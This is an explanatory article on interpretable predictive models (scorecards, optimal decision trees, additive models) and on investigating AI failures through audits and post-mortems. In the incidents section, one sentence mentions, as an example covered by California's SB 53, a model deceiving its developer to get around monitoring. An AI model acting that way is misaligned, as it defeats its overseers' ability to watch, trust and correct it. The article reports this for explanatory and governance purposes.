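# Interpretable models in high-consequence decisions, and how to investigate AI failures

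## What interpretable models, black-box models and post-mortems are

An interpretable model is a predictive model whose calculation is simple or structured enough for a person to follow and check. A black-box model is one whose calculation is too complicated for a person to follow or is kept secret by its owner. Hospitals, lenders, courts and vehicle makers use predictive models, and researchers have argued for a decade over whether interpretable models could replace black-box ones wherever a mistake has serious consequences. When a system in use fails, somebody has to find out why. Software engineers call both that investigation and the resulting report a post-mortem.

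### Training, testing and ways of being wrong

A predictive model is a formula that turns known facts about a case into an estimate of something unknown. In a hospital alarm for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), the facts might be age, temperature and laboratory results, and the estimate is the chance that the patient will develop sepsis. To set the numbers in the formula, developers usually collect records of past patients whose outcomes they know, then run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers until the estimates fit those outcomes closely.

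A flexible enough formula can reproduce old records and still be useless for the next patient, so developers test a model on records that were not used to train it. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, separate internal validation, on data from the same population, from external validation, on patients from another place, period or setting. External validation is the harder test, but a faulty model can pass both. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, recounts the case of a model for predicting death from pneumonia that assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. This was correct in the records, because asthmatic patients had received more aggressive treatment and fewer of them died. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed treatment would have withdrawn the care that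 had lowered their risk.

The basic measures all come from one table of counts. Suppose an alarm runs on 1,000 patients, 40 of whom develop sepsis (the numbers are invented).

| | Developed sepsis | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 30 | 100 | 130 |
| No alarm | 10 | 860 | 870 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of patients the model got right, here 30 plus 860 out of 1,000, or 89%. An alarm that never went off would score 96%, because when the event is rare, accuracy mostly measures how rare it is. Ward staff care more about the ten missed cases (false negatives) and the hundred false alarms (false positives). This alarm catches 30 of 40 cases, a sensitivity of 75%, and 30 of its 130 alarms are right, a positive predictive value of 23%.

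Most models produce a probability, and a person then picks the threshold above which something happens. A lower threshold misses fewer cases but raises more false alarms. Van Calster and colleagues argue that the choice should rest on medical grounds. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each operation on a woman who has cancer. Among 894 women, that threshold gave 414 correct warnings, 164 false ones, 296 correct all-clears and 20 missed cancers. The model was 79% accurate, which is lower than the invented alarm above, but it missed fewer than one in twenty cancers.

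Two further measures concern the probabilities themselves. A model has good calibration if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 20 in 100 patients given a 20% risk have the condition. ADNEX's probabilities were too low overall, as the women had 23% more cancers than the probabilities predicted. AUC ("area under the curve") measures only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. ADNEX scored 0.91. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave that score unchanged, although even the women at highest risk would then be advised against advanced surgery.

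A model with a high AUC can also raise many false alarms. Epic Systems, an American hospital software company, reported that 731 hospitals were using the second version of its sepsis model in August 2025. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The AUC also depends on what counts as a case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC of 0.86 for the same model when each hospital stay counts as one case, and 0.62 when each prediction does, with roughly 24 false alerts for every true one.

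### Two ways to be a black box

Complexity and secrecy are different obstacles, and Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, separates them. Epic's two sepsis models make a convenient pair. The first was a logistic regression, which is at bottom a weighted sum of the patient's measurements; Epic kept it proprietary, but a clinician who had the weights could in principle have worked through it. The second adds up the outputs of many decision trees, and publishing it would not by itself make it readable. (A simple form did not make the first one good. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research on admitted patients in which it caught 33% of cases and 12% of its alerts were right.)

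Rudin's example of secrecy without complexity is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Experts designed it from surveys, and its documentation suggests that it would be an interpretable model if the company published it. A published neural network is complex but not secret. Anyone can see its inputs and run it, though nobody can follow its arithmetic in any useful sense. A court can order a company to disclose a formula, but disclosure won't make a complicated formula simpler. A company that profits from a secret formula also has a reason to make it long, because, as Rudin notes, outsiders can easily reverse-engineer a short one.

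An interpretable model also differs from a black-box model whose outputs are explained afterwards. Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone with both a recent missed payment and a high share of accounts in arrears. The lender can give a refused applicant those two conditions as the complete reason, because the model computed nothing else. A lender with a black-box model has to rely on a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the output. Often that method is a second, simpler model fitted to imitate the first. It might give the same reason, but only as an estimate of what the black box did. Rudin argues that such estimates must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the black box could replace it. She also holds that interpretable models need not be less accurate on data of this kind. Lipton is warier of post-hoc explanation than its enthusiasts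 but does not dismiss it. He observes that people are interpretable only through post-hoc explanations, and that the process by which they explain their decisions may differ from the one by which they make them.

### Readable to whom, and how far

Interpretability comes in degrees, usually described with terms from Lipton's paper. The strictest is simulatability, which means that a person can take the inputs and the model's numbers and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. A five-line scorecard meets this standard. A large decision tree is harder to classify, because the path for any one patient may be short while the whole tree is far too big to hold in mind.

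Decomposability is a weaker requirement. Each input, number and step should have its own meaning, even if the whole model is too much to compute by hand. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa et al., 2026) classes shallow trees as simulatable and additive models as decomposable, since an additive model has a separate curve for each input that a person can plot and inspect. Algorithmic transparency, the last of Lipton's notions, concerns the training procedure. One can prove that training a linear model will settle on a unique solution, but there is no such guarantee for modern deep learning.

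No model has these properties merely because of the family it belongs to. Lipton argues that an unwieldy list of rules or a very deep tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Readable parts can also mislead: the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. A simulatable model may not be decomposable, because a person can work through a five-term formula by hand without knowing what the terms stand for if each one is an engineered combination of other quantities. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) therefore seems to oversimplify when it treats the three notions as nested, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent.

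Whether a model is interpretable also depends on who is reading it. A statistician who has the coefficients may find a sepsis model clear, while the nurse it pages sees only a number. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft engineering standard that accounts for this by grading a system's transparency separately for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers, rather than giving it a single score. Transparency here is broader than interpretability, since it includes manuals and records. Each grade runs from 0 to 5, and a robot can score well for one group and badly for another. For a robot's user, level 1 is a manual. For an accident investigator, level 4 is a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and movements, along with the robot's main decisions and the reasons for them.

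### Decisions where an error is costly

An operational decision is one that people or machines make repeatedly in running a service or a vehicle. It is high-consequence if a single error can cause serious harm. Machine learning's usual practices developed on low-stakes tasks. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) gives handwriting recognition and online advertising as typical examples, and warns that when stakes are high, even one false positive or false negative may be too many.

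The errors differ in their effects and in how easy they are to notice. A missed sepsis case delays treatment, and after a long run of false alarms, staff learn to ignore the next one. A vehicle can hit something because it fails to brake, or it may be hit from behind because it brakes for a shadow. A lender may never learn that it wrongly refused a loan, because the applicant has no chance to show that she would have repaid it.

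Some models advise a person and others act automatically. Epic's alerts go to clinicians, who can compare them with what they see at the bedside. Automatic braking acts without human approval because there is no time for a person to decide. A loan score can be one of the things an officer considers, or it can directly trigger a refusal letter. The difference matters in European law. Broadly, Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

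Interpretability helps people who use a model's advice at the moment of decision, because they can see what the model leaves out. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, so judges have to account for that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know this. Nobody can read a braking model in the half-second before it acts, so its interpretability can only help engineers who check it beforehand or investigators who examine it afterward.

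### Audits, incidents and post-mortems

An audit is a planned examination of a model against stated requirements, before or during its use. A hospital might require its sepsis alarm to catch 60% of cases with a tolerable number of false alarms, and test that on its own patients. It can't rely on another hospital's settings. Wong and colleagues found that Epic's sepsis model caught 60% of cases at a score of 14 in one health system and 37 in another.

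An incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour causes harm or breaks the limits set for it. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not, as when a loan officer spots a mistyped income before the refusal goes out. Official definitions differ on which events count as incidents, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) show in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, accepts alleged harms and near-harms. Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" requires actual harm. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, falls between the two because it covers certain events that only raise the risk of catastrophe, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, uses "incident" only for actual harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025)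 notes that the OECD uses "hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

The disagreement has practical effects, because investigators can learn much of what they would learn from an accident from a near miss, without the casualties. International aviation rules require investigators to look into near misses without assigning blame, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026). Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI.

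A post-mortem is a structured investigation of an incident and the written report on it. In Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter on how the company runs its services, the report covers what happened, its effects, what people did to contain it, the causes, and the steps that should prevent a recurrence. Teams agree beforehand which events require one. A typical trigger is a monitoring failure, which usually means that a person found the problem before the software did. The reports are blameless, because people who expect punishment keep quiet. Their writers assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes a similar review for hospitals, with staff from several disciplines. It includes cases in which the AI's role is plausible but uncertain, which is sensible because the review often has to establish whether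 the AI contributed. Reviewers look for contributing factors, which are conditions without which the incident would have been less likely or less harmful.

The form of a model affects what an auditor can check before a failure and what an investigator can reconstruct afterwards. COMPAS, for example, needs 137 answers entered by hand. Rudin estimates in her lecture slides that if one entry in a hundred is wrong, a form has a 75% chance of containing at least one mistake. The slides also describe Glenn Rodriguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated score. With a published five-line scorecard, an auditor could work out beforehand how much one wrong entry would change the result, and a prisoner could redo the sum afterwards. With a secret or very complicated formula, the auditor has to probe it from outside, and the investigator depends on which records survive and how much access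 the owner allows. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality ratings from a proprietary model made by BreezoMeter. The model rated the air as good while people were finding ash on their cars, and Rudin says outsiders will never find out how it went so wrong.

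## How scorecards, decision trees and additive models are built

Interpretable models for high-consequence decisions mostly work on tabular data, in which each column has its own meaning, such as age or the number of missed payments. A scorecard awards points for conditions and adds them up. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no tests. An additive model uses a separate curve for each column to turn its value into a contribution, then sums the contributions. Experts have drawn up scorecards by hand for about a century, and trees and additive models are decades old. Computers can now search for the best model among those small enough to read, and can sometimes prove that no better one exists.

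### Scorecards

CHADS2, a score for stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat, is a typical scorecard. It gives two points for a past stroke and one each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and a table converts the total into a risk. A panel of experts chose those items and points. Developers who build a scorecard from data instead have usually fitted a logistic regression and rounded its weights to whole numbers.

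Rounding the weights to whole numbers can badly distort a scorecard. In *FasterRisk*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) give an example in which weights of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Three conditions drop out of the score, and the strongest counts no more than the next two. Some developers therefore multiply the weights before rounding, so that the largest becomes 5. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, tried this on records of released prisoners. The resulting card ranked people almost as well as the best card they found (an AUC of 0.69 against 0.70), but its probabilities of rearrest were off by 24 percentage points on average, against 2 for the best card. Scaling up every weight by the same factor keeps the cases in the same order but pushes their probabilities towards 0% or 100%.

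Ustun and Rudin's own method, RiskSLIM, makes the whole numbers part of the search. Among all cards whose points are whole numbers in a small range, typically −5 to 5, it looks for the one with the lowest value of

average logistic loss + C₀ × (number of conditions with non-zero points)

The logistic loss for one past case is the negative logarithm of the probability that the card assigned to the actual outcome. If a seizure occurred, the loss is 0.1 for a card that gave it a 90% probability and 2.3 for a card that gave it 10%. The loss is therefore much higher for confident mistakes than for accurate probabilities. C₀ is the largest reduction in fit that the developer will accept to remove one more condition. Developers can also require, for example, that the card have at most six conditions or that a known risk factor never lower the predicted risk.

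With 11 possible values for each of dozens of columns, no computer can try every card. RiskSLIM instead uses the fact that the logistic loss is bowl-shaped, so any flat plane touching it lies below it everywhere else. A few such planes together give an underestimate of the loss that is quick to compute. The search divides the possible cards into regions and uses the underestimate to calculate a floor for each region, a value that no card in the region can beat. It discards any region whose floor is above the value of the best card found so far, and divides the others further. The optimality gap is the difference between the best card's value and the lowest remaining floor, as a share of the best card's value. A gap of zero proves that the card is the best one allowed.

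Ustun and Rudin ran RiskSLIM for 20 minutes on each of six datasets, with a limit of five conditions per card. The optimality gap was zero on two datasets and within 10% on three more, but it was still 28% on a set of spam emails. A gap of zero means that no better card meets the requirements. If that card is poor, the developer knows that the requirements are too strict or the columns hold too little information, and that more searching won't help.

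### One patient through 2HELPS2B

The best-known RiskSLIM card is 2HELPS2B, which estimates the risk that a patient in intensive care will have a seizure. Neurologists use it with an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. Ustun, Rudin and doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital built it from 5,427 recordings at 41 hospitals, with 87 candidate variables. The name is a mnemonic for the card's six items.

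| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Any EEG pattern with a frequency above 2 Hz | 1 |
| Epileptiform discharges | 1 |
| Lateralised periodic discharges, lateralised rhythmic delta activity or bilateral periodic discharges | 1 |
| A pattern with superimposed fast or sharp activity | 1 |
| Prior seizures | 1 |
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |

| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
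| Risk of seizure | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | over 95% |

An invented patient with a head injury has had a seizure before. The EEG shows scattered epileptiform discharges and lateralised periodic discharges that repeat about once a second, which is too slow for the frequency point. That makes three points and a risk of 50%. The table saves the reader from calculating the risk with the formula 1/(1 + e^(3 − total)), which gives one half for a total of 3. If a second neurologist also finds brief rhythmic discharges, the total rises to 5 and the risk to 88%. If she decides instead that the scattered discharges were interference from an electrode, the total falls to 2 and the risk to 27%. Checking the findings takes a trained reader, but anyone on the ward can check the sum and see how much each finding matters.

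*Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score for Inpatient Seizure Risk* (Struck, Tabaeizadeh and colleagues, 2020) validated the card in a separate group of patients and used it to recommend how long to record. An hour is enough for a patient with no earlier seizures and no epileptiform findings, while a patient who scores 2 or more needs at least 24 hours. Users of a short formula can still be unsure what its number refers to. Ustun and Rudin define the outcome as a seizure in the next 24 hours, but QxMD's online calculator, *2HELPS2B Score*, gives the same percentages for the next 72. The calculator also warns that the score does not apply after a cardiac arrest, which nobody could work out from the points.

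The hospital later asked for a version that was quicker to use. RiskSLIM found the best four-input card that met further requirements, such as a limit on how many frequency thresholds a doctor had to check. A fifth input would have raised the AUC from 0.80 to 0.82, but the doctors decided this was not worth the extra reading time.

### What FasterRisk changed

RiskSLIM's proofs take time, and the search is much slower when columns largely repeat each other. In tests by Liu and colleagues, RiskSLIM could not finish within 15 minutes for cards of more than two conditions on the COMPAS court data, or more than one on a set of credit records. Their own program, FasterRisk, skips the proof and usually takes minutes.

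The program first builds models with fractional weights. It uses a beam search, which adds one condition at a time and keeps the ten best models at each size. This can find the best five-condition model only if that model contains one of the four-condition models it kept. The program then swaps single conditions in and out of the winner to collect alternatives that fit nearly as well. Finally, it multiplies each model's weights by a series of numbers, usually 20 of them, and rounds the results one weight at a time, choosing the order and direction expected to reduce the fit least. It keeps the best rounded version of each model.

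Multiplying before rounding ruined the probabilities on the rearrest card. FasterRisk avoids this because its conversion table divides the total by the same multiplier. The division also allows finer steps. On a RiskSLIM card, one point always multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which raises a 50% risk to 73%. On one FasterRisk card for breast lesions, a point raises a 50% risk to only 58%. Liu and colleagues prove a limit on how much fit the rounding can lose, but the beam search may have missed a better set of conditions. The user gets a collection of cards from the Rashomon set (all models of a given kind whose error is within a chosen margin of the best one) and can choose the card that makes the most medical sense.

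### Trees, and why greedy splitting misses good ones

A decision tree starts with one test, such as whether a patient is over 70, and sends each case down one of two branches to another test or to a leaf, which holds the prediction. A rule list is a lopsided tree in which at least one branch of every test ends in a leaf, so it reads like "if this, then high risk; otherwise, if that, then medium risk." Trees are usually trained greedily. The algorithm picks the single test that best separates the outcomes, repeats this within each branch, and then prunes branches that do little to improve the predictions.

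A greedy method can miss two tests that predict the outcome only when used together. Suppose 400 maintenance records for a pump are divided equally among the four combinations of two valves being open or closed, and the pump failed whenever exactly one valve was open. Half of the records with valve A open show a failure, and so do half of those with it closed, so testing A alone doesn't improve the prediction, and the same is true of B. A warning light that is right 60% of the time, whatever the valve positions, predicts failure better than either valve alone. A greedy method therefore tests the light first, and because neither valve improves the prediction within the light's branches, it stops with 40% of cases wrong. If it continued, it would need eight leaves to get every case right, while a tree that tests A and then B needs four.

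Real data produce milder versions of this. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a 2021 survey, shows a standard test problem on which the greedy method CART grew a tree with 16 leaves, while an optimal search settled on nine. (The survey is *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), and the search was GOSDT.) What bothers Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, is less that greedy trees fall short than that nobody can tell by how much. Their program GOSDT, pronounced "ghost", looks for the tree with the lowest value of

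share of cases wrong + λ × (number of leaves)

If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf has to correct at least one case in a hundred to justify its penalty. For any group of records, GOSDT calculates an upper and a lower bound on the best achievable value. The upper bound comes from making the whole group a single leaf. The lower bound is the penalty for one leaf plus the mistakes that no tree could avoid because some records agree in every column but differ in outcome.

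For the pump, the upper bound starts at 0.51 (half the cases wrong, one leaf) and the lower bound at 0.01. Once the search has tried A followed by B, it has a tree with an objective of 0.04. Any tree with more than four leaves has a leaf penalty above 0.04, so the search can rule out all such trees without building them. The best tree with three leaves or fewer gets a quarter of the cases wrong and has an objective of 0.28. The upper and lower bounds now meet at 0.04, which proves that the tree is optimal. GOSDT also identifies each subproblem by its records, so it solves the subproblem only once even if several series of tests lead to it. If someone stops the search early, the gap between the bounds limits how far the current tree could be from the best one.

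An optimal tree is optimal only for the stated objective, and plain error is often the wrong objective. On the invented sepsis figures, a one-leaf tree that never raises an alarm has a lower error than the alarm that caught 30 of the 40 cases. GOSDT can use other objectives, including one that counts each missed case as several false alarms. Under that objective, the alarm scores better than the one-leaf tree once a missed case counts as more than about 3.3 false alarms. A person has to choose that number, and a proof that the tree is optimal doesn't show that the number was chosen well.

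The search also slows down as the number of columns grows. GOSDT needs yes-or-no columns, so a laboratory result with 500 different values becomes 499 columns, one for each possible cut-off. Some programs skip cut-offs between neighbouring cases with the same outcome, but Lin and colleagues constructed a dataset where this lowers the best possible accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. The 2021 survey estimated that a search of about ten minutes can handle thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no columns. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) speeds up GOSDT with guesses from a larger model made of many small trees. On court and credit data, the faster version reached a given accuracy sooner than a commercial program for optimal trees.

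### Falling trees

An ordinary tree may put its most urgent cases at the end of a long branch. Falling rule lists avoid this by ordering their rules from highest risk to lowest, but a single chain of rules is restrictive. *Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026) allows branches. When one side of a test is a leaf and the other side continues, the leaf's share of positive cases (deaths, say) must be at least as high as that of any leaf further down the other side. One of the paper's examples predicts death in intensive care from the worst readings of the first 24 hours.

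The objective is the share of cases wrong plus a penalty for every test that leads to two further tests. With a high penalty the result is a rule list, and with no penalty it can be a full tree. A depth limit and a minimum leaf size keep the model short. The search program, GRAVITree, returns all the near-optimal trees it finds. The requirement that the share of positives fall from one leaf to the next helps it discard candidates early. If a group of records has a higher share of positives than the last leaf above it, at least one leaf made from that group must also have a higher share than that leaf, so the search can drop the test that produced the group.

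Branches help on some data. On census records used to predict high income, falling trees got 20% of cases wrong and rule lists 29%, though the trees needed about one more test to reach each positive case. Compared with ordinary small trees, the results are mixed. On a heart-disease dataset, falling trees missed fewer positive cases (20% against 24%) and reached them in fewer tests, but made slightly more errors overall. On two datasets about reoffending and one about credit, ordinary trees reached the positive cases in fewer tests, even though falling trees are designed to reduce that number. The ordering is also only partial. When a tree splits into two long branches, the leaves in one are not ordered relative to those in the other, so a nurse with a patient in each would have to compare the printed risks.

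### Additive models

Scorecards with cut-offs are already close to additive models. One of the FasterRisk cards for breast lesions gives 1 point for being 45 or older and 3 more for being 60 or older. Plotted against age, the contribution is a staircase that stands at 0, then 1, then 4. An additive model gives every column a curve like this, with as many steps as the data support and no need for whole numbers:

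log-odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + a few two-column terms such as f₁₂(x₁, x₂)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. They can take any value, so adding contributions never produces a probability below 0% or above 100%. β₀ is the starting value for everyone, say −3.0 in an invented sepsis model. A patient's age adds 0.6, her lactate level 1.1 and her blood pressure 0.4, and a two-column term adds 0.2 because low blood pressure is more dangerous at her age. The total is −0.7, or a risk of 33%. She and her doctor can list the contributions by size and see exactly what the model computed.

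The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a modern way to fit the curves. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues released it with a Microsoft software package in *InterpretML* (2019). Ordinary boosting builds many small decision trees, each of which corrects part of the error left by the ones before. Those trees mix columns freely, so the result is a black box. In an EBM, each tree uses only one column. Training fits a small tree on the first column to the model's current error and adds a small fraction of that tree's correction to the model. It does the same for each remaining column in turn, then starts again at the first. For the best results, Nori and colleagues recommend 5,000 training rounds that each apply a hundredth of the correction.

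After training, the program adds up all the trees that used age to get a single staircase-shaped curve for age. It repeats the training on random subsets of the data and averages the curves, which smooths out chance patterns in the sample. A procedure called FAST ranks the possible pairs of columns, and the program keeps the most important pairs as two-column terms, which a user can inspect as heatmaps. The finished model makes a prediction by looking up one number per term and adding the numbers, so it uses the thousands of trees only during training.

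### Where readable models mislead

All of these models depend on input features that the reader understands. RiskSLIM's spam scorecard is short enough to memorise, and it subtracts points when an email contains the word "George". That rule presumably worked for the people whose email supplied the data, but it would be confusing anywhere else.

Columns that rise and fall together cause a less obvious problem. Suppose two blood tests almost always agree, and a rise of one unit in both adds 1 to the log-odds of death. A model can fit the records by adding 1 per unit of the first test and nothing for the second, by adding 0.5 per unit of each, or by adding 2 per unit of the first and subtracting 1 per unit of the second. These models give nearly the same predictions for past patients, but a doctor who reads the third would conclude that a high result on the second test protects people. The models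 also give different predictions for a new patient for whom only the first test is high, adding 1, 0.5 and 2 per unit respectively.

EBMs cycle through the columns in small steps partly to reduce this problem. When two columns are near-duplicates, this tends to split the effect between them. That is safer than giving them opposite signs, but it makes each test look about half as important as the quantity they both measure. If an expert deletes one of the curves as redundant without retraining the model, the model loses about half of a real effect.

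Deleting terms is still a common way to keep an additive model readable, because the number of possible terms grows quickly with the number of columns. Thirty columns give 30 curves and 435 possible pairs, and a hundred columns give 4,950 pairs. A person can study any one curve in a model with hundreds of terms but can't hold the whole model in mind. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) proposes training the full model first and then having an expert prune or extend it, even if the final version is less accurate. More complicated terms make a model harder to read. According to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), EBMs can also include terms that combine three columns, but the overview plots leave these out, so an engineer could inspect every plot and still miss part of the model.

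## How much accuracy an interpretable model costs on tabular data

An interpretable model is often as accurate as a black-box model, or nearly so, when the outcome depends partly on chance, as loan defaults and rearrests do. It can be much less accurate when the outcome follows a complicated rule exactly. Researchers have disagreed since 2001 about which case is typical, and many test sets are too small to settle the question.

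### Breiman's dilemma and Hoadley's scorecard

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, discusses a 2001 paper by the statistician Leo Breiman, known as "Two Cultures". Breiman invented the random forest, a black-box model that combines many decision trees. He criticised other statisticians for drawing conclusions from simple formulas without checking how well the formulas predicted. But he thought the most accurate models were complicated, and he called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction.

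Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair, Isaac (now FICO), replied that he had not run into the dilemma. He had built models with 27 to 36 facts about each borrower, and all did equally well on the test sample. He then adjusted the scorecard for overlapping groups of borrowers, in case some facts mattered more in combination, but nothing improved on the single scorecard. The scorecard also slightly beat a neural network with 2,000 connection weights that a colleague had trained on the same data. Breiman answered that Fair, Isaac's method was an exception.

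Rudin thinks Hoadley described the normal case. In her view, Breiman saw a trade-off because the simple models he had in mind were linear formulas and trees grown by CART, the greedy method he helped create in 1984. A linear formula has to change the risk score by the same amount for every extra year of age, while an additive model can let the risk of rearrest fall through a person's twenties and then level off. CART's B for prediction was a grade for one search method, which may have missed a better tree of the same size.

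Rudin's claim is narrower than people often assume. In the paper that made the argument famous, she calls it a myth that there is *necessarily* a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and says that on data with meaningful columns there is often no significant difference in performance between complex models and much simpler ones. She also criticizes a widely copied chart from DARPA, the American defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. The chart has no units on its axes and no data behind it. The belief in such a trade-off is still common. In *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) introduce their project by saying that people often have to choose between interpretable models with limited performance and black boxes. They present this as common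 experience, not as a measured result.

### The Rashomon set in symbols

Breiman also noticed that many quite different models often fit the same data about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Breiman took it as a warning against inferring causes from a single well-fitting formula. Rudin now uses the idea against him, arguing that if there are many good models, some of them are probably simple.

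To state this precisely, let F be a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. Let L(f) be the share of training cases that a model f gets wrong, and let f* be the model in F with the lowest share. For a chosen margin θ, the Rashomon set is

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

and the Rashomon ratio is the fraction of the class that belongs to it:

Rashomon ratio = |R(F, θ)| / |F|

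Suppose F holds 10,000 small trees, the best of them gets 20% of cases wrong, and θ is 0.01. If 300 trees get at most 21% wrong, the ratio is 3%. Models whose weights can take any value are too numerous to count, so *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) uses volumes instead of counts. Rewriting the same models with different parameters can change the volumes, so the ratio can change even when the models don't.

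The first half of Semenova and her co-authors' argument is about sampling. If 1% of 100,000 complicated models are good, a simpler class of 526 models drawn from them at random has a more than 99% chance of containing a good one. If only 0.1% are good, the simpler class needs about 5,200 models for the same chance. They acknowledge that simple models aren't chosen at random, but simple classes can be spread fairly evenly among complicated ones. For example, any smooth curve has a step function close to it.

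They therefore replace the lottery with two conditions. Every good complicated model must have a simple model within a small distance δ, and a small change in a model must produce only a small change in its loss. If both hold, every ball of radius δ that fits inside the Rashomon set contains a simple model. A Rashomon set that fits more non-overlapping balls therefore guarantees more simple models that are nearly as good.

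### Why noise helps simple models

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attributes large Rashomon sets to noise in the outcomes, meaning that two people with identical records can have different outcomes. For example, whether someone is arrested within two years of leaving prison depends partly on whether he finds a job, which the data can't include in advance.

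Their argument has four steps. In an invented example of the first, one model gets 10% of cases wrong and another 15%. If a fifth of the outcomes flip at random, the error rates become 26% and 29%, so the gap shrinks from five percentage points to three. Each model's error rate also varies more between samples of the same size, because error rates near 50% vary more than those near zero. Both changes make it harder to tell which model is better.

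In the second step, this variability makes performance on the training records a less reliable predictor of performance on new cases, especially for flexible models, because they fit the random variation in those records. In the third step, the analyst uses cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the records and tests it on the rest, finds that the flexible models do worse than they seemed to, and moves to a simpler class. When Semenova and colleagues simulated this with CART on four datasets, cross-validation selected shallower trees as they added noise. In the fourth step, a larger share of the models in the simpler class perform nearly as well as the best model in that class, because adding a level to a tree creates many new trees, most of which perform badly.

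Semenova and colleagues prove the fourth step for trees under two conditions that they consider usual. Every leaf of a good tree must have a clear majority, and the data must contain enough useless columns, meaning columns that can't produce a good tree on their own. They also computed the ratio for trees and linear models on 19 datasets, and it fell as the models became more complex. In a separate experiment, they flipped up to a quarter of the outcomes in 12 datasets, and the number of near-best trees of depth four rose on average.

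### What the argument leaves unproved

A Rashomon ratio compares the models in a class only with the best model in that class. For example, 40% of all one-question trees might come within a point of the best one-question tree, and all of them could be useless. Only the third step connects a simple class to good performance, because there the analyst moved to that class after simpler models did better in validation. The conclusion therefore depends on validation results from the data in question, and no theorem here shows how much accuracy a five-line scorecard will lose.

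The researchers acknowledge several other gaps. The most useful guarantee in the 2019 paper assumes that a simple model is among the models that are near-best on all future cases, which nobody can check. In the 2023 paper, the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets is mostly experimental. Its results also concern simple error counts, and may not hold for measures under which one badly misjudged case can outweigh thousands of others. "Simpler" is also relative. A tree with 60 leaves is simpler than a forest of 500 trees, but it is still too complex for a nurse to keep in mind.

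The argument also fails when there is no noise, as its supporters say it should. Suppose a pump fails exactly when an odd number of its ten valves are open, and all combinations are equally common. A decision tree needs 1,024 leaves to predict this perfectly, and a tree that tests only nine of the valves is right half the time. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) say in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* that such cases are easy to construct. They also apply the point to post-hoc explanation. A black box's outputs contain no noise, because the same inputs always give the same output. A simple model trained to imitate the black box will therefore usually lose some accuracy in the imitation, even where a simple model trained on the real outcomes would have matched the black box.

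### How small a difference a test can detect

A claim that two models are equally accurate is only as reliable as the test used to compare them. Suppose an interpretable model gets 800 of 1,000 test cases right. The standard error of its accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), about 1.3 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.5 points, on either side, from 77.5% to 82.5%. Narrowing it to half a point on either side would take nearly 25,000 cases.

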